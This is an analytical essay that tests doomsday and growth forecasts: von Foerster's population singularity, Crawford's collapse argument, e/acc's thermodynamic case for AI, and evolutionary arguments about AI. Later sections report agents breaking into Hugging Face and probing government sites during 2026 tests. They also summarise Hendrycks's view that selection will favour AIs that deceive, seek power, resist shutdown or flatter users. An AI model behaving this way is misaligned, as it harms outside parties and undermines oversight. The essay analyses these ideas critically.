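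The year was a serious result of the fit. Unlike Adams's date, it doesn't depend on the unit of time, since counting in months would change the number at the top of the fraction but leave the date alone. The formula also had a possible mechanism behind it. Larger populations produce more inventions, better farming and better medicine, and these allow the population to grow faster still. Suppose the growth rate per person is proportional to the number of people:

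(1/N) × dN/dt = N/C, or dN/dt = N²/C

C is a constant. To solve this, we can look at how 1/N changes:

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −1/C

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

The time remaining is C/N. With C at 180 billion, close to the 1960 fit, a world of one billion people has 180 years left, one of two billion has 90, and one of four billion has 45. The first doubling takes 90 years, the second 45 and the third 22½. Each takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings fits into 180 years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, as in many of the figures quoted for AI progress, and never reaches infinity.

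In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, Willms writes the equation more generally as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where a is a constant. Growth is exponential if k is zero, but N reaches infinity in a finite time if k is even slightly above zero. The 1960 paper used 24 population estimates for dates between the start of the Christian era and 1958, and its best value of k was about 1.

A population can't be infinite, so the equation must stop holding before the singularity. The date from such a fit is only an outer limit on how long the pattern can last. It doesn't show what will end the pattern or how much earlier that will happen.

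### What the authors wanted

The 1960 paper assumed that people would avoid nuclear war, co-operate across the world, find unlimited food and keep multiplying at an ever faster rate. On those assumptions, von Foerster wrote, our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he didn't expect this to happen. He wanted to show that food technology could not keep up with such a curve for ever, and he proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population at a chosen level. Heavy taxes on families with more than two children would be one way to do it. (He had three.)

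His forecast was therefore conditional, of the kind Popper thought respectable, and he hoped people would make it false. Its weak point was the condition that growth would keep accelerating unless governments stepped in.

The paper provoked a long argument in *Science*. The following March, letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) and others, together with a contribution from von Foerster's group, filled about ten pages of the journal. Discussion continued into the 1980s. The bibliography in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a second paper by the original authors, in 1962, on the difference between projections and forecasts, and a 1975 article on whether doomsday was on target. In 1987 Umpleby reported that the population was still ahead of schedule.

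He was right, as the United Nations' estimates show.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth the formula requires that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

The formula predicted the population well for more than thirty years, and its errors were underestimates. But anyone who checked only the size of the population would have missed the turning point. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then slowed, while the growth that the formula required kept rising. The required rate overtook the actual rate in about the middle of the 1970s. By 1987 the population was growing at about 1.8 per cent a year instead of the required 2.5, and it was still above the predicted size only because it had earlier grown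 faster than the formula required.

A few facts about childbirth would have shown roughly when the formula had to fail. The Hutterites, a North American farming community known for very large families, grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1880 and 1950, close to the fastest natural growth on record. The growth rate predicted by the formula passed 4 per cent in 2002. By the start of 2024 it was more than 34 per cent, which would be impossible even if every woman of childbearing age were always pregnant. This is kinetics applied to people. The maximum growth rate depends on how long pregnancy lasts and how many women there are, and nobody could have found it by fitting a curve to population totals.

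In October 2026, five weeks before the formula's predicted doomsday, the world has about 8.3 billion people, while the formula gives more than a trillion. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna has arranged a *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* on the sense and nonsense of such predictions.

### Refitting the curve

Population data never fixed the date of the singularity very firmly, because near a singularity a small change in the shape of the curve can move the date by decades. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. In the interactive version of the model in Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if readers change the exponent.

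Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns this kind of growth into a straight line, so departures are easy to see. From about 1800 to 2000, the data follow a nearly straight line that leads to a singularity in 2030. After 2000, they bend away from it.

He also found that the pattern had not held throughout history, although von Foerster had assumed it had. Before about 1700 the population followed a slower curve of the same type, with a singularity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. The best fit in 1700 would therefore have put doomsday eleven centuries later than the best fit in 1960. The constant C changed when people's circumstances did, as Popper would have expected of a trend.

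Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

Far from 2030 this formula almost matches the old one, but the extra term τ², where τ is 32 years, keeps the denominator above zero. The population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and declines. He expects some such change for a physical reason. In the old formula the time that growth takes keeps shrinking, and he argues that it can't shrink far below a human lifetime. In his fit it never falls below 64 years.

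This is a good reason to expect the acceleration to end, but it doesn't imply a peak in 2030. The peak falls in that year because Yakovenko chose a function that is symmetrical about the old singularity. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier chosen one in which growth is fastest at the singularity and the population then levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects it because growth was already slowing by 2000, thirty years too early for the singularity he finds. That counts against Kapitza's curve but leaves many others to choose from.

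The symmetry also means that in 2062 the population would have to be back at its fitted level for 1998, about 5.8 billion, which is 2.4 billion below the peak. More than 60 million people now die each year, and the United Nations expects the number to reach around 90 million by 2050 as the world ages. That makes roughly 2.6 billion deaths between 2030 and 2062. Unless death rates soared, the population could fall that far only if there were just a few hundred million births in those 32 years, about as many as the world now has in two or three years. The United Nations' 2024 projection has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Its assumptions about future birth rates could easily be wrong, but it follows each age group separately, so it can't leave out a whole generation by accident.

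Yakovenko's predicted population peak already looks too low. The United Nations estimates that the world passed 8.23 billion people in 2025. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but if the population keeps growing at the recent rate of about 70 million a year, those figures will pass his maximum by the end of 2026.

Yakovenko forecasts that yearly carbon dioxide emissions will also peak in 2030. He set the centre of the carbon dioxide curve at that year to match the population curve, so the agreement between the two curves isn't independent evidence.

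### Forty years behind

Chris Crawford, who used coins to argue that civilisations fall apart, also makes an argument that depends on rates from the start. *Why all advanced civilizations inevitably destroy themselves* (2025), another essay on his Erasmatazz website, begins with how technologies combine. Farming, irrigation and the wheel together made the watermill possible. The more technologies a civilisation has, the more combinations it can try, so technology grows faster and faster.

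People adapt more slowly than technology changes. Crawford thinks we spend our first forty years learning how the world works and the rest of our lives running it on what we learned, so a society is always best adapted to the technology of about forty years earlier. He draws technology as a rising exponential curve and adaptation as the same curve shifted forty years to the right. The gap between the curves grows without limit, and he concludes that every civilisation must eventually lose control and collapse. He thinks this explains why we have never met visitors from other stars.

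To see what the diagram proves, suppose that technology doubles every twenty years and that we can measure it in units of some kind.

| Year | Technology | What society has adapted to | Gap | Share adapted to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| 100 | 128 | 32 | 96 | 25% |

The gap grows 32-fold in a century, but the share stays at a quarter. On any exponential curve, the gap grows while the share stays constant. If technology is T₀e^(gt), where g is its growth rate, and the lag is L years, the gap is T₀e^(gt) × (1 − e^(−gL)), which increases with t, and the share is e^(−gL), which doesn't depend on t. Similarly, a household whose debts always equal a quarter of its rising income owes more every year but isn't heading for bankruptcy.

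The better measure depends on how technology does harm. If the danger comes from unsafe machines, and the number of safety inspectors grows in line with the number of machines, the share is the better guide. If a single badly guarded virus could kill millions, the number of laboratories beyond anyone's control matters more than their share of the total. Crawford worries about engineered viruses, so he has some reason to prefer the absolute gap. But he would then need to estimate how large a gap a civilisation can survive. The gap on his diagram widens from the start, and he doesn't say how large it must be to become fatal.

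The choice of units also affects the curve for technology. To compare the computers he has owned, Crawford multiplies their processor speed, working memory, storage and display memory, and finds that the latest is 10¹⁹ times as powerful as the first. If each of the four had grown 60,000-fold, the product would be about that large. But a machine with 60,000 times as much of each isn't ten quintillion times as useful, or as hard to get used to. Crawford says his computers are now good enough for his needs.

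His account of combinations would support a stronger conclusion than he draws. He counts six interactions among three technologies and thirty among six, so the number of interactions grows roughly as the square of the number of technologies. If new inventions appeared in proportion to these interactions, technology would follow von Foerster's equation and reach infinity at a finite date. The share to which society had adapted would then fall towards zero, even with a fixed lag. But most pairs of technologies produce nothing useful, and inventors need time and money to try them. The 1960 formula also gives reason to doubt that such growth can last.

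Crawford offers another version of the argument that avoids the problem with ratios. In this version, society can absorb only a fixed amount of change each year, so its adaptation follows a straight line. An exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line, and after that both the gap and the ratio between them grow without limit. The mathematics is right, but the argument depends on whether society's capacity to adapt is really fixed.

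He defends that premise in *Capacity for Change* (2025). He writes that species take tens of thousands of generations to adapt to a major change through their genes, while human culture can adapt in a handful, or about a century. Because spare capacity uses resources, competition removes any ability to adapt faster than present conditions require, just as a Nevada power station with tsunami walls would lose the contract to a cheaper design without them. He argues that a species able to speed up its own adaptation wouldn't evolve either, since evolution doesn't select for future needs.

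Culture is a counterexample to this. By Crawford's own figures, it made humans thousands of times quicker to adapt than their genes allowed, and it has kept changing since. Scientists identified the poliovirus in 1908 and had a vaccine in 1955, a delay close to his forty years. In 2020, getting from the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to an approved vaccine took less than a year, because biotechnology had sped up the response as well as the threats. Political adaptation is more uneven. Governments agreed to limit the gases that destroy the ozone layer in 1987, thirteen years after chemists warned about them, but Crawford can fairly point out that forty years of warnings about the climate have achieved much less.

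People can also cope with new technology by ignoring most of it. Crawford admits that he has learned only the basic functions of his television and phone, and that seems to be enough for him. To date the collapse, he would have to measure how much change a society must absorb each year, how much it can absorb, and how fast both are growing. Without those figures, his line and his curve could cross centuries from now or could already have crossed.

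## Does thermodynamics make the growth of AI inevitable?

Chris Crawford fears that accelerating technology will destroy civilisation. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) want it to accelerate further, and they think thermodynamics gives them reason to expect that it will. Two of them, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the case in a list of short points. (Both names are pseudonyms. Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon.) Their argument runs roughly like this:

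1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. This is dissipative adaptation, an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which it has happened.
2. Living things are good at capturing energy, and copying themselves makes them better at it, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
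3. Intelligence is a faster version, because it lets living things find resources sooner. Companies, states and the capitalist economy are larger organisms that do the same.
4. More intelligent systems will therefore have the advantage, whether they consist of cells or silicon.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Steps 2 to 4 are bridge principles that extend the argument from atoms to animals, companies and computers. Step 5 turns a forecast into advice. All four depend on step 1, which is a claim about physics.

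In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) similarly describe the growth of complex systems, from the first cell to planet-wide neural networks, as one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". They argue that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, and that halting the growth of computing would therefore go against the nature of life.

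That can't be true of open systems in general. Suppose 3 amps flow into two wires connected in parallel, one with a resistance of 1 ohm and the other of 2 ohms. The current splits into 2 amps and 1 amp, and the wires give off 6 watts of heat. An even split would give off 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the second wire would give off 18. The actual split is the one that produces the least heat. The chemist Ilya Prigogine showed that many systems close to equilibrium behave this way. England's idea concerns systems much further from equilibrium, where there is no such simple rule.

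### A process and its reverse

The mathematics starts from work that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, studied systems that an outside force can push as far from equilibrium as it likes. One of his results compares the chance that molecules follow a particular path with the chance that they follow the same path backwards, like a film in reverse:

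chance of the path / chance of its reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the system releases into its surroundings along the path, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, kT is about 4×10⁻²¹ joules. If a molecule's path releases that much heat, the path is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse. If it releases ten times as much, the ratio is about 22,000. A one-kilogram book that falls off a table releases about 7 joules, so the ratio has nearly 10²¹ digits, which is why books don't jump back onto tables.

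This is where the word "exponentially" in the *Notes* comes from. But Crooks's relation compares a path only with its own reverse, and Jezos and Bayeslord want to compare different futures. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, reports an anonymous referee's objection that a path can be far more likely than its reverse without being more likely than other routes from the same starting point. A pencil balanced on its tip releases heat whether it falls to the left or the right, and in either case it will never stand up again unaided. The relation therefore gives no reason to expect it to fall one way rather than the other.

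### What decides between two outcomes

England and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did derive an equation for comparing different outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles that starts in one state and might reach outcome A or outcome B within a given time. They wrote the relative chances, P(A) and P(B), as a sum of four terms:

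ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(A)/R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B.

| Symbol | What it measures | Which outcome it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ω | The number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome | The one with more arrangements |
| R | The chance of returning to the start in the same time | The one behind lower energy barriers |
| Ψ | The average heat released on the way, divided by kT | The one whose formation releases more heat |
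| Φ | A correction for how much that heat varies | The one that releases heat more reliably |

The second term makes an outcome more likely if the system can easily leave it again, because a low barrier speeds up movement in both directions. The same kind of barrier keeps diamonds from turning into graphite, so the equation includes kinetics as well as thermodynamics.

Dissipative adaptation comes from the last two terms. If two outcomes have equally many arrangements and are equally easy to reach, the one whose formation releases more heat more reliably is likelier. Without those conditions, the outcome that releases less heat can easily be likelier. Suppose A and B have equally many arrangements and the heat hardly varies. Forming A releases 20 kT of heat and forming B releases 10 kT, which adds 10 to the right-hand side in A's favour. But A also lies behind higher barriers, so its chance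 of return is e⁻³⁰ while B's is e⁻¹². The second term then subtracts 18. The total is −8, which makes B about 3,000 times as likely as A.

Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their equation would be useful. To find R, a physicist would have to know the rate of every possible change in the system, and could then simulate the system instead. The heat terms also depend on averages dominated by extremely rare paths. They got round the second problem by counting only the likely paths, but they still needed R. Rather than calculate it, they argued that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that many different ones should be equally easy to reach. Among these, the likely outcomes should be ones with a history of absorbing a lot of energy. This is plausible for some systems, but someone has to check it for each one.

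They also built an example where the equation works as they hoped. A particle sits in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal barriers on either side. An outside force makes the energy of the left-hand position and its barrier rise and fall together, so that the particle stays equally likely to return from either side. If the barriers are 10 kT high on average, the particle is about 150 times as likely to jump left as right at the best moment of the cycle, and about 27 times as likely over the whole cycle. Only the jumps to the left release heat. They admitted that they had contrived the equal chances of return, and noted that much of the heat in a driven system can come from cycles that lead nowhere, like a car engine idling at a red light.

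Perunov and colleagues added a second example in the version published in 2016, in which two kinds of self-copying things compete. This example gives the *Notes* some support, because the faster copier wins in the equation, as it does in Darwin's theory. But this result adds little to what biologists could already predict from the rates of copying.

The equation applies to a definite set of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays constant, while an outside force does work on the particles. A data centre roughly fits, since the grid supplies it with power and air or water carries away its heat. But to compare two futures for the AI industry, a forecaster would need to know the probability that each future would run backwards, atom by atom, to the present.

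Nobody can estimate that, and leaving it out would cause an enormous error. Suppose two futures differ only in that the first has one more 100-megawatt data centre, which runs for a year and releases about 8×10³⁵ kT of heat. If heat alone determined their probabilities, the first future would be e^(8×10³⁵) times as likely as the second, yet companies often cancel data centres. If both futures have a reasonable chance of happening, the other terms must cancel the heat term almost exactly, so we can't tell from the heat alone which future to expect.

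### Energy in the past and energy now

Jezos and Bayeslord claim in the *Notes* that matter will end up capturing more energy. Dissipative adaptation doesn't guarantee this even where it occurs, because the equation counts the heat that a system releases on its way to an outcome, not the energy it captures once it gets there.

*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) describes simulations of 20 particles on a line that formed and broke springy bonds at random while an outside force shook one of them at a fixed frequency. The particles can bond in roughly 10³⁹ patterns, each of which vibrates differently. In the main simulation, stretched bonds broke less often than relaxed ones. Patterns that resonated with the shaking stretched more and so lasted longer, and the system came to absorb much more energy than a random pattern would.

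Kachman and colleagues then changed one rule, so that stretched bonds broke more often. The resonating patterns shook apart, and the system ended up in patterns that absorbed less energy than those that form without any shaking. They still count this as dissipative adaptation, because the system absorbed energy to get there. They also acknowledge that their original rule doesn't match most molecules, whose bonds tend to break faster under strain.

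Two years earlier, England had warned against assuming that dissipation must always increase. He noted that sound can make a goblet vibrate but can also shatter it. A forecaster who applies the idea to industry would have to know which rule industry follows. A firm that grows quickly on borrowed money might become harder to dislodge, or it might go bankrupt, and either result would fit the theory.

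### A tree, the Earth and the universe

The *Notes* apply the principle to everything from cells to the cosmos. It gets less informative as the system gets bigger.

A single tree comes close to meeting the equation's conditions if we draw a boundary around it and its soil that lets only light and heat through. The leaves store a few per cent of the sunlight as chemical energy, which turns into heat later when the tree uses its sugar or its wood rots. The rest becomes heat at once. Without the tree, the light would fall on the soil and become heat there. The tree makes little difference to the total, so dissipation can't be the main reason it is there. A car park would often dissipate more sunlight than a wood, since fresh asphalt reflects about 5 per cent of sunlight and broadleaved trees about 15 per cent.

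A defender can object that this result depends on where the boundary is. If it encloses a patch of air a hundred metres up, nearly all the sunlight passes through. Anything in that patch that absorbed light would increase the dissipation there, even though the ground below would have absorbed the same light anyway. On this view, critics should ask whether dissipation favours life in any system, rather than pick systems in which it doesn't.

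The principle may well work inside some well-chosen boundaries, and those cases could matter to research on how life began. But a principle that works only there can't support a forecast about all of civilisation. And if someone chooses the boundary after seeing where life grows, they haven't predicted that growth.

We can also draw the boundary around the whole Earth. Most of the entropy in Gibbins and Haigh's budget comes from sunlight turning into heat, which would happen on a dead planet too. The Moon, which has no clouds to reflect light, turns about a quarter more sunlight into heat per square metre than the Earth does. The Earth is distinguished by its chemistry, including liquid water and the reactions possible in it. The equation lumps all of that into the return term, so a scientist who wants to know whether a planet will develop life still has to study the chemistry.

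The equation doesn't apply to the universe as a whole because, as far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside it to do work on it or take away its heat. The ordinary second law does apply, but it doesn't favour civilisations. Dropping matter into black holes would produce far more entropy than building computers. In 2010 the astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver estimated that the black holes in the observable universe hold hundreds of trillions of times as much entropy as all its stars, gas and light. Dropping one kilogram of anything into a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun adds about 10²⁵ joules per kelvin. At the present rate, human energy use would take more than six million years to produce that much.

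Jezos and Bayeslord want civilisations to turn free energy into "utility", so they might answer that they care about more than entropy. But utility isn't a quantity in thermodynamics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), whose author has some sympathy for e/acc, objects that free energy can do useful work, but people decide what counts as useful. The author imagines AI systems that rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, and asks what the point would be.

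### Opposite forecasts from one law

Li (2026), writing in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, also starts from the second law but expects AI to cause an ecological crisis. Every computation turns usable energy into waste heat. Technology firms must keep building or fall behind their rivals. More efficient chips make computing cheaper, so people use more of it. Li concludes that efficiency and markets can't solve the problem, and calls for democratic control of computing and a limit on its scale.

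Li is more careful about causes than Jezos and Bayeslord, and writes that thermodynamics "registers" the consequences of these processes but does not cause them. The causes Li gives are economic, and so is the article's best evidence, such as the report that data centres use about 21 per cent of Ireland's electricity.

Li cites Prigogine's work on irreversible processes to claim that the damage is permanent. But in thermodynamics, "irreversible" only means that total entropy can't go back down. A lake warmed by a power station will cool after the station closes, because the heat escapes to the air and then to space. Some ecological damage is permanent, such as the loss of a species, but people know that from biology.

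Zhu and Zhu manage to draw both kinds of conclusion in one paper. Having called growth an imperative, they warn that waste heat could push the planet past a limit. They describe the total as a sum:

total heat = today's heat − heat that AI saves + heat that AI produces

Zhu and Zhu expect AI at first to prevent more heat than it produces, for example by planning better shipping routes, and later to produce more than it prevents. They sketch four possible courses for civilisation. On the accelerationist course, people put all the heat savings into more computing until the planet reaches its limit, where an unexpected shock such as a large solar flare could push it over. Zhu and Zhu prefer a middle course on which total heat never rises above its present level.

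This advice doesn't fit their premise. If open systems naturally maximise dissipation, a policy to cap it should fail, and if the cap can work, growth isn't an imperative. They also recommend AI because it would reduce civilisation's waste heat, even though they expect nature to favour AI for dissipating more.

| Author | Premise from thermodynamics | What else the argument needs | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
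| Adams | Useful energy runs down | Thought is a form of energy | Thought will decline |
| Jezos and Bayeslord | Driven matter comes to dissipate more | Intelligence is the best way to dissipate | AI will grow, and people should speed it up |
| Zhu and Zhu | Open systems maximise dissipation, and computing gives off heat | AI will save more heat than it produces, for a while | AI should grow under a cap on heat |
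| Li | Computing degrades energy | Competition forces firms to expand | AI will damage the planet unless society limits it |

A sound law can be used to predict opposite things, because the forecast also depends on the initial conditions, as with Popper's breaking thread. Gravity makes a stone fall, but it makes a helium balloon rise by pulling harder on the air that the balloon displaces. The second law will hold whether AI flourishes, stalls or ruins the climate, so being certain of it gives no reason to think any of these futures more likely than the others. The case for each has to rest on the claims in the third column of the table, most of which concern economics and could be tested with figures on energy use, prices and investment.

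### Why urge people to do the inevitable?

If thermodynamics guarantees that intelligence will spread, it seems pointless to start a movement to help it spread. Jezos and Bayeslord also warn that trying to keep civilisation as it is would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure", so they evidently think people could choose badly.

Popper discussed an older version of this puzzle in *The Poverty of Historicism*. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that a society can't skip the natural phases of its development or abolish them by decree, but that it can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Popper observed that this leaves people only one reasonable kind of political action, acting as midwife to changes that are coming anyway. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he attacked the moral side of the idea, the view that coming might is right, which he called moral futurism. He replied that even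 someone who knew the future would still have to decide whether to support it. For example, being sure that a dictator will take power doesn't create a duty to help him.

A reader who commented on the *Notes* similarly imagined a doctor who can treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body return its nutrients to the soil.

The best defence of e/acc, and a coherent one, is that a law can fix the direction of a change while people affect its speed. Everyone dies eventually, but it still makes sense to tell people to wear seat belts, because doing so can delay death. The founders of e/acc could likewise see themselves as catalysts for a change that must come, like the enzyme that speeds up the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide.

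The defence assumes that physics has fixed a direction, but England's equation doesn't fix one for AI. The defence also makes the forecast much weaker, because if people can speed up the change, they can presumably slow it down too. If they could delay it for ten thousand years, calling it inevitable wouldn't help anyone making plans now.

Speed can also determine the result. Chemists can turn carbon monoxide and hydrogen into methane with a nickel catalyst or into methanol with a copper one. Thermodynamics favours methane, but factories make millions of tonnes of methanol from these gases every year because the copper catalyst speeds up the reaction that makes methanol and not the one that makes methane. Anyone who can choose which processes to speed up therefore has some choice about the outcome.

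*Where Is This All Heading?* reaches much the same view by comparing the spread of AI to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The author thinks that some great change may be unavoidable but that its "exact orientation" isn't settled in advance. Similarly, the iron minerals in cooling lava become magnetic whatever anyone does, but they line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which is far too weak to have made them magnetic by itself. If AI is similar, small influences at the right moment could matter a great deal, which is a reason to think carefully about them rather than simply go faster.

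Jezos and Bayeslord could make a weaker claim, since they sometimes write of a thermodynamic "bias" rather than certainty. Urging people to act makes sense if the outcome is only likely. But they would then need to say how strong the bias is compared with the effects of laws, wars, prices and public opinion, and the *Notes* give no way to measure it.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies chose to pause some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training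 environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, saying it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

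These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of the e/acc claim, that nobody can stop the process. They are also some evidence against Li's view that competition makes restraint impossible, although a company that can survive stopping for a few weeks might not survive stopping for a year.

They don't refute the claim that AI will keep growing in the long run. A defender can fairly reply that other companies carried on, and that Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. But this reply relies on competition. It would fail if the few companies able to train such models all agreed to stop, or if governments made them stop, even though the laws of thermodynamics would be unchanged.

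No pause, whether it lasts several weeks or several decades, can count against a forecast that has no date. If e/acc's supporters treat every new model as the law at work and every pause as a temporary exception, that is special pleading. To make a forecast that could fail, they would have to say how much computing they expect by a given year and how long a pause would show that they were wrong. To work out those figures, they would need to know how many companies can afford the largest training runs, how customers and governments react to accidents, and how OpenAI will decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

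## What can biological evolution tell us about the course of AI?

Jezos and Bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of thermodynamics. Other writers on AI start from evolution itself. The novelist Samuel Butler did so in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when he predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. More recent authors have used evolution to predict how AI systems will behave, whether their abilities will improve suddenly, and when they will match human intelligence.

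### What varies, what is inherited and who selects

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. These conditions don't require DNA or even life, so languages and computer programs can meet them too.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems will meet all three. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, interprets heredity loosely. Each version only has to resemble the one before, so a model trained from scratch counts if its developers reuse earlier designs or data. On that reading he is clearly right, but the process of selection differs greatly from case to case. (A model's weights, in the table, are the numbers inside it that training adjusts.)

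| Population | What varies | What is inherited | Who or what selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial AI models | Design, size and training data | Methods, code and data from earlier models | Developers, customers and regulators |
| Models that anyone can download | Changes made by users | Most of the original weights | Thousands of separate users |
| Coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system | Changes that an AI model writes into an agent's code | The rest of the parent agent's code | Scores on tests chosen by people |
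| Programs in Tierra, a simulated ecosystem | Random changes to the code | The rest of the parent program's code | Competition for memory and processor time |

Hendrycks also cites an equation that George Price published in 1970, which applies to all four rows:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × d)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and d is how much an individual's copies differ from it in the trait. E is the average over the population. Cov, the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

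Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). If users copy each flatterer three times and each of the others once, the covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2. With exact copying, the share of flatterers rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. If users instead copy each flatterer once and each of the others three times, the share falls to 25 per cent. If the original copying rates hold but developers retrain half of the flatterers' copies to stop flattering, the second term is −0.375 and the share falls to 37.5 per cent.

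The equation is a piece of algebra that holds in all three cases. To predict whether flattery will spread, we need to know what users want and what developers change, and Lewontin's conditions don't contain that information.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. The individual need not intend to be selfish. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mother then mates again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would lose out to the genes of more violent lions.

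The second premise is that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. A company that closely supervises its AI agents pays more and works more slowly than a rival that doesn't. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI for this reason, and he thinks the most successful agents will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but he expects selfish agents built by others to outcompete them.

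He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and can also break the law when nobody will notice, so he expects it to do better. But having more options doesn't always help an agent spread. A cashier who would steal whenever he was sure of getting away with it has more options than an honest one, but shopkeepers prefer the honest one if they can tell them apart. The argument is much stronger where customers can't tell which kind of agent they are getting, or where they share in the proceeds of the lawbreaking.

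Hendrycks adds that AI evolution could be extremely fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. That might be true of small changes to an agent's instructions, which take seconds. But each generation has to last long enough for differences between agents to affect how many copies each one leaves. If customers choose agents by their yearly profits, a generation takes at least a year, however fast the computers are. Even many generations don't guarantee a particular trait, as Lenski's experiment with bacteria showed.

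### Breeding and blind selection

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), objects that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that it applies to AI, he uses Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies. To show that it produces selfishness, he relies on wild animals such as lions, where selection is blind because nobody chooses the parents. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks set aside the distinction between blind selection and breeding in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but it does affect which traits we should expect. Henry Adams similarly used one word for both physical energy and the vigour of a society.

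Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, so they think AI is domesticated too. People at OpenAI chose to build GPT-5 and decided how to train it and when to release it. GPT-5 didn't arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing to survive.

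They also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Animals mostly inherit small variations from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. The greatest difference is that engineers can foresee some effects of their changes.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army could select the deadliest AI weapons while controlling every copy. Breeders can also produce aggression unintentionally. Egg producers kept hens in groups but bred from the hens that laid the most, some of which did well by attacking their cage-mates. In a 1996 study, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages by their combined output. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in his group cages fell from 68 per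 cent to about 9 per cent, and the number of eggs per hen housed more than doubled.

People controlled reproduction in both cases, but they measured different things. So predicting which traits AI developers will select for requires looking at what the developers measure and what those measurements miss.

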